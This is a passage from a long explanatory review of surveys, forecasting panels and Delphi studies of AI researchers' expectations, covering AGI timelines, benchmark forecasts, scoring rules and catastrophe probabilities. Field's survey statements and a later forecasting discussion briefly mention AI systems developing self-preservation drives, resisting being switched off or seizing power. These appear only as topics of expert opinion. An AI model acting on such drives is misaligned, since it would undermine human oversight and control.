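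If most of them chose the last reason, ESPAI's percentages would be weak evidence of what researchers believe. If they chose the first two, both surveys' results would still hold. Comparing the two question orders would also be informative. If 3% named existential risk when the worry question came first and 15% when it came second, the UCL result would partly measure what comes to mind unprompted. With 1,000 people in each half, 30 people would have named it in one and 150 in the other, a difference much too large to be chance.

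### Whether current methods lead to AGI

Surveys of attitudes also ask researchers what they think of their field's direction. For a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) brought together a panel of 24 researchers and surveyed its wider community. Its office staff prepared and sent out the questionnaire, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% of respondents worked in North America.

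In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scaling up means building larger systems with more data and computing power. "Current AI approaches" includes more than language models, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers only to them.

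The 76% may not describe all 475 people. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the result would come from about 260 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

The AAAI question was about a method, so the answers do not show that researchers think AGI is impossible or far away. Someone who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2030 could be among the 76%. The result is therefore compatible with the UCL survey, in which 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or give a date, so their respondents may have had quite different things in mind. Even so, the 51% fits poorly with the team's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. The team bases that conclusion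 on researchers' main worries, but a person can expect superintelligence and still worry more about fraud.

UCL respondents' main worries varied with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 2% named hype, compared with 10% of those who did not. For existential risk or alignment, the figures were 5% and 1%, respectively.

When AAAI respondents were asked to choose between two goals, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so neither this result nor the 76% figure covers researchers' views of systems released since then.

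### Scientists who expect both benefits and harms

Someone who thinks that AI's risks and benefits balance may expect a lot of both or very little of either. A survey has to ask about risks and benefits separately to tell these views apart. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did so. Bao emailed 29,655 US-based researchers who had written AI-related papers in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 2,352 responded. They rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from "not at all likely" to "certain". Five were benefits, including a stronger economy and better health, and five were risks, including greater inequality, threats to personal liberty and the loss of jobs to automation.

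O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 article in which Bao and two co-authors divided the scientists into groups. The largest group, 40.9%, were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Extinction was not among the effects in the questionnaire, so "high risk" here means that a scientist thinks harms such as job losses are likely, not that she expects a catastrophe.

In the dissertation, Bao inferred the scientists' groups from their answers using latent class analysis. This method assumes that the respondents are a mixture of a few hidden types, each with its own chance of giving each answer. A computer adjusts these chances and the sizes of the types to reproduce the combinations of answers in the data as closely as possible. The researcher repeats this for different numbers of types, compares the results using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra types,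 and then names the types.

Suppose there are two equally common types of scientist, supporters and sceptics. Supporters call economic benefits likely 90% of the time and greater inequality likely 20% of the time. The figures for sceptics are 40% and 90%. A scientist named Ines calls both effects likely. A supporter would do so 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and a sceptic 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so the method gives a two-thirds chance that Ines is a sceptic.

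The researcher now adds a third type, as common as each of the others, who calls each effect likely 90% of the time. This type would give Ines's answers 81% of the time. Ines's answers haven't changed, but she moves to the new type, which the researcher names "ambivalent", because there is now a 60% chance that she belongs to it and only a 27% chance that she is a sceptic.

Something similar happened to Bao's real respondents. The dissertation and the 2025 article both sorted scientists from the 2022 survey into five groups. For the article, Bao and the co-authors used latent profile analysis, a related method for numerical scores. The results differ a good deal:

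| Group | Benefits and risks they expect | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, article | US public, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High benefits, high risks | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | High benefits, low risks | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | Low benefits, high risks | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Middling levels of both | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low levels of both | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

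The ambivalent share is almost the same in both analyses, which makes it fairly trustworthy. The sceptical share falls by more than half and the ambiguous share triples. The dissertation left out 153 people who worked in the arts and humanities or did not consider their work related to AI, but that is too few to explain such large changes. A claim that one scientist in five was sceptical about AI in 2022 would therefore depend heavily on the method of analysis.

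Grouping survey respondents can't prove that they fall into separate types. A program told to divide a thousand adults into three groups by height will produce a short, a medium and a tall group, although height varies continuously. Grouping also can't show why people hold their views. Bao found that sceptical scientists were more politically liberal than the other groups, but this doesn't establish that their politics made them sceptical.

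### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind researchers' disagreements about risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Most of the participating safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey.

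Participants rated their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in earlier interviews with AI experts. Among the results were these:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
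| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The last figure is consistent with the AAAI result, though Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

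Field concludes that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tends to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. The second group expects AI to try to preserve itself and thinks researchers should worry about it.

This is a plausible account of how the beliefs fit together, but it goes further than the analysis supports. Field measured which answers were correlated and did not sort people into groups. He drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people will hold one belief without the other.

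The two views overlap. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, assuming that the same people rated both. One of these beliefs belongs to the tool view and the other to the agent view, but they are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

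Comparisons between professions are weaker still. Field's average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, such as 1.86 (13 divided by 7), so they probably come from just seven people.

Field also found that many participants knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample would produce some of the correlation on their own.

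In an experiment within the same survey, Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the four readings. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because only 87 people got past this stage and a passage that takes under five minutes to read teaches people little about a field.

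## Forecasting panels and the accuracy of expert forecasts

ESPAI and the attitude surveys record what researchers think at one moment. Their organisers seldom find out which respondents were right. When the average answer changes between two rounds, they also can't easily tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. Forecasting panels can address both problems because their organisers question the same people repeatedly and score the answers once the outcomes are clear.

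### How a panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Members receive five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as an ESPAI questionnaire takes. Superforecasters spent 90 minutes.

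Panel members also write down their reasons, which can show why two people disagree. For example, two experts drew opposite conclusions from AI progress over much the same period. One thought that nothing in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid change in the next five years. The other found the progress immense and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

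The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. ESPAI pays respondents $50 regardless of their answers.

The organisers award prizes for accuracy, so they have to say in advance what will count as an event happening. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Even carefully worded questions can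 be ambiguous, and the institute discarded an earlier one about AI tutoring in schools because members had read it in opposite ways.

The effort puts some experts off. The number who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

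Suppose Lena and Omar forecast the same three events:

| Event | Outcome | Lena's forecast | Lena's score | Omar's forecast | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a coding test by December | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A company's revenue doubles | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A regulator blocks a product | No | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.27 |

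Omar was closer on two of the three events, but Lena has the better average, because squaring makes a confident mistake very expensive.

Exaggerating would also worsen Lena's expected score. If she believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

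This holds only if the reward rises steadily with accuracy. If a few top scorers win large prizes, a forecaster may do better by gambling on extreme answers, as the LEAP researchers acknowledge.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they can be compared only between people who answered the same questions. As a rough guide, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 on the institute's benchmark of real-world events.

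Many LEAP questions are about amounts, such as a benchmark score in 2030. For these, members usually give three figures, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. The scoring rule weights errors to match these percentages. For the 25% figure, it penalises an estimate that is too high three times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so nobody gains by shifting all three figures in one direction.

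### The 2022 tournament

The institute used some of these methods on a smaller scale before LEAP. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialised in one of those threats.

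The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments before finalising their forecasts. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together lead to agreement.

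Experts gave higher probabilities of disaster than superforecasters did. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median final forecast of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts on particular threats and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI. The median AI expert gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

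Four months of shared arguments should have narrowed the disagreement if it came mainly from facts that only one group knew. The disagreement persisted, which suggests that the groups differed in something harder to pass on, such as how much weight to give a plausible argument about an unprecedented event. It is also possible that a prize does little to make people revise their views.

### Who sits on LEAP

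LEAP covers more fields than the researcher surveys do. The organisers made a separate list for each of four:

| Field | Whom the organisers listed | People listed | Completed at least one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited AI authors and authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 |
| Economics | Leading economists, including those who study AI | 773 | 66 |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models and technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 |
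| Policy | Research staff at institutions that work on AI policy | 881 | 96 |

That is about 7% of the people listed. The organisers also asked each invitee to recommend two people likely to agree with them and two likely to disagree, a sensible precaution against recruiting only like-minded people. With these recruits included, the first three waves had 339 experts, grouped by current job: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

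LEAP has two comparison groups, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, so they may think harder about forecasts than other Americans do.

Some kinds of expert were much more likely to join than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original list and 28% of the respondents, while employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the list but only 8% of the respondents. The organisers correct for this by weighting some people's answers more heavily, so that the panel matches the list in age, experience, employer and several other characteristics. This weighting hardly changed the main results.

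This is a better check than ESPAI's organisers have made, because it covers affiliation with a movement known for its concern about AI. But weighting assumes that the few company employees who joined have similar views to the many who did not.

LEAP found only small differences between the four fields, few of them statistically significant. This counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and computer scientists are enthusiastic. LEAP provides less evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if the sceptical academics and confident company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were typical of their groups, LEAP might not have detected the difference.

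The differences between experts and the public were much clearer. For 68 forecasts, it was plain whether a higher or lower answer meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of these and more on 21%.

### Questions that only a panel can settle

Some important questions cannot be settled by an outside fact. Experts may reasonably disagree, for instance, about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Organisers can instead ask an intersubjective question, which they score against a panel's later answers. LEAP's members, for example, forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

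The method gives everyone the same target, but it also changes what they are forecasting. If Ruth expects a system that meets the definition in 2035 and thinks her colleagues will take another five years to accept it, she should answer 2040. If the panel's membership changes in the meantime, or its members come to expect more of anything called AGI, the answer changes even though the technology is the same.

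In another question of this type, members forecast what share of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 23% for "rapid" is therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability. The first release of the LEAP paper did not make this distinction, and the institute later corrected the error.

Waiting for the panel's verdict is impractical when the date is 2100, so organisers may compare forecasts with one another now. In reciprocal scoring, one of the methods the institute has considered, people earn rewards for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. If the other group is trying hard to be right, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the right answer yourself. This fails if both groups share a mistake, such as underestimating AI, because forecasters would then earn rewards for matching each other's error.

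### What the panel expected in 2026

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included the question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the threshold differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

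The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047. Because these dates assume that the panel will agree, they are earlier than the years by which members think AGI is more likely than not.

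LEAP's date is eight years later than the 2042 that ESPAI respondents gave in December 2024 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in several ways. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and permits a higher cost than human labour. Some of the gap may come from the delay before a majority of experts agrees that AGI has been reached. The panel's mix of professions may also contribute, but this is less likely because forecasts differ little between fields.

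The same wave produced these comparisons between the groups:

| Median forecast or share of group | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which a model completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task a model completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

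The institute also repeated a question from the first wave, about nine months earlier, which asked members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The scale goes from 5, for a product such as a leading windscreen wiper, to 10, for something as important as the rise of humans. Credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

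These increases can't come from a change in who answered. But they are small, and while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point. No one can check the ratings, because the institute considers the scale too subjective to score. The first wave had no question about the date of AGI, so the panel can't show whether its members' dates have changed since then.

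In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Experts therefore treat the speed of progress as one of the main influences on the danger, which ESPAI's single question about extinction can't show.

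The superforecasters gave smaller disasters a higher probability than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts therefore expect people to live longest in the scenario they consider most dangerous. They do not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives in either scenario.

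### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of research on when AGI will arrive. The number of resolved forecasts is growing, but most were made only one to three years ahead.

One of LEAP's clearest misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%.

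A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems and the forecast of 14% meant about two. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that none of them had solved. The experts' forecast was still clearly too low, but a miss of three problems is a small basis for any claim about AI in general.

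Progress on longer software tasks has also been faster than experts forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by how long human experts need for the tasks that the model can complete. When the eighth LEAP wave opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes short of the forecast and more than four-fifths of the increase expected by December.

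The forecast was for the end of the year, so this isn't yet an error. The test is also slightly imperfect, because the survey stayed open until 11 May and some members may have answered after seeing METR's result.

The 2022 tournament allows a longer view. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

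| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In all four cases, progress was faster than either group thought likely. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because all four depended on better language models. Someone who underestimated language models would miss on all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

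Epoch AI adds the results of a survey by the AI Digest, whose 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them had heard of it through social media or a newsletter. They were unusually worried and expected rapid progress, with half predicting HLMI by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
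| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most benchmarks, perhaps because they expected fast progress and progress happened to be fast that year. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI attributes much of that error to respondents who assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, when it grew almost fivefold.

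ESPAI's older milestones are harder to score because the organisers never set up a procedure for deciding when one had been reached. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of translating text about as well as an amateur by 2024, and of writing good high-school essays by 2026. Language models could arguably do both by 2023. The same researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but the 2023 round still listed this as a future task.

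### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities. Results on the four tournament questions and on LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench and OSWorld were all higher than the typical forecast, and only the result on SWE-bench Verified was clearly lower. But forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In 2022 the tournament's experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, which was 60 times the actual amount.

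Respondents to the AI Digest survey also greatly overestimated how many Americans would regard technology as the country's main problem. Experts have therefore underestimated AI only in some respects. They have underestimated how well models would do on tests with clear answers, and sometimes how much customers would pay, but they have overestimated AI's progress on at least one household chore and how quickly voters would become alarmed.

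It is reasonable to move expert dates for AGI somewhat earlier, because someone who was surprised by language models in 2022 and by coding models in 2025 has probably been too cautious about software. But the tests that produced these surprises mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models against it. LEAP's definition of AGI also covers the work of managers, social workers and teachers, and nobody has scored forecasts about those jobs. ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers physical tasks such as laundry as well.

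Newer forecasts may also be less biased already. LEAP's superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, so they seem less cautious than earlier superforecasters were about the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, giving an average probability of 24.6% to the four outcomes that occurred, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts' 8.6% would earn a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% about 0.95. Both scores are very poor, since 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

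Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, possibly because experts expected more progress in their own fields whether or not it came. The climate experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon removal, which made their forecasts less accurate on both. Optimism about their own field made the AI experts more accurate, but 38 questions are too few to show whether such optimism usually improves forecasts.

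In LEAP's early waves, experts tended to expect more AI progress than superforecasters wherever the two groups disagreed, but by the eighth wave superforecasters forecast slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. Newspapers that still present superforecasters as the more sceptical group about AI progress are relying on results from 2022.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This doesn't make them safe to use for forecasting AI, because a rule of no change would have missed every advance in the tournament's AI questions.

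Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, enough to move an average forecaster above roughly five in six of the others. It may have been more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and it was not more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. These results support using medians for short-term questions. They give less support for using them on AI benchmarks, where most people erred in the same direction and averaging could not cancel the error.

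### From short-term accuracy to long-term risk

LEAP's organisers hope to use the accuracy of forecasts that can be checked soon to judge those that can't be checked for decades. If the forecasters who were right about 2026 shared a view of 2050, that view would deserve extra weight.

So far, forecasters' short-term accuracy gives little indication of whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of the main long-term risks was close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate over a single year as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

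The tournament result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the resolved questions were not about AI. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen need not carry over to forecasting whether AI will seize power. A more basic reason to expect little connection between benchmark and extinction forecasts is that benchmark forecasts depend on how quickly models improve, whereas extinction forecasts also depend on what goals those models have, whether people can still switch them off and how governments react. Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark until 2040, yet one could put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

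More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has not, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.0001 and the experts' 0.0081, which are nearly equal. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. The experts would then have a better record on when AGI arrives, but their 3% forecast for extinction would still be untested.

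## Delphi studies, interviews and structured debate

Delphi studies, interviews and structured debates let experts explain their answers more fully than surveys do. In a Delphi study or a debate, experts can also change their answers after reading other people's reasons, whereas survey respondents usually answer alone and never learn why a colleague gave a figure ten times higher than theirs. All three methods take more of each person's time than a short questionnaire, so they involve fewer people, often volunteers or contacts of the organisers.

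### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND published an early experiment with the Delphi method in 1963. In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert rates the same items and gives reasons, without seeing anyone else's ratings. The organisers plot the ratings, remove the names from the comments and send both to everyone. In the second round, the experts compare their ratings with the group's and keep or change their own. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the ratings stop changing. Because the experts don't know who wrote which comment, a famous professor's opinion should carry no more weight than a junior researcher's.

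Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than $100 billion of damage by 2030:

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Bashir | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dev | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Elif | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Mean | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 58 points | 35 points | 12 points |

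The experts may have converged because they learned something. Perhaps Elif had counted all cybercrime, not only attacks that use AI, until someone's comment made her reread the question. But she may also have noticed that she was alone at the top of the chart and moved towards the others without any new reason. That can be reasonable, since a group's average often beats an individual's forecast, but it means the five final answers contain less independent judgement than they seem to.

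Answers can also converge because people drop out of the panel. If Dev and Elif had quit after the first round and nobody had revised their answers, the remaining answers would have ranged from 2% to 10%, a gap of only 8 points.

Organisers can check whether dropout skewed the results by comparing the first-round answers of experts who stayed with those of experts who left. To separate learning from conformity, they could show a random half of the experts only each other's comments and the other half only a chart of the group's answers. If the chart-only half converged just as much, the reasons in the comments probably had little effect.

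### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that MIT FutureTech ran between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

The team emailed people from its own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these ways, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 participants evidently came through professional contacts or a public self-nomination form, and there is no response rate for them. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Again, few participants worked for frontier companies (nine of the 227 who named their type of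 employer).

In total, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. Losing the other 58 probably did not change the results much. If those who stayed gave a risk a 20% probability on average and those who left would have given it 10%, including everyone would lower the average only to about 18%.

The 24 risks came from a classification that condenses 1,725 entries from earlier lists. The risks include biased decisions, fraud, job losses, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of experts eligible to rate each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but specialists in a risk may also be the people most worried about it.

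For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once for a future in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once for a future in which they make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts gave to the top level. Under business as usual, it exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that experts rated most severe overall:

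| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

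With pragmatic mitigations, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. The higher figures assume that nobody adds any protection, so they are not forecasts of what will happen. The team deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The count of 18 is not a consensus either. Saeri and colleagues did not test for agreement on these probabilities, and they say that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The published figures are means, so a minority of experts with very high estimates could raise a figure above 10%.

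The 18 risks also overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. For example, a virus designed with AI would count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The team did not ask for a combined probability.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the ratings, one another's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The organisers also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest option. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore reflect inertia.

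The team did test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Experts generally rated AI users and the affected public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as most responsible. They reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference arises because the median can be at the top of a five-point scale only if at least half of the experts choose the top rating, whereas ratings spread evenly across the scale have a median in the middle.

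### What counts as a catastrophe

The two thresholds in the study's summary, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are examples from a scale that covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and civil rights. An outcome qualifies if it reaches the top level for any one of them.

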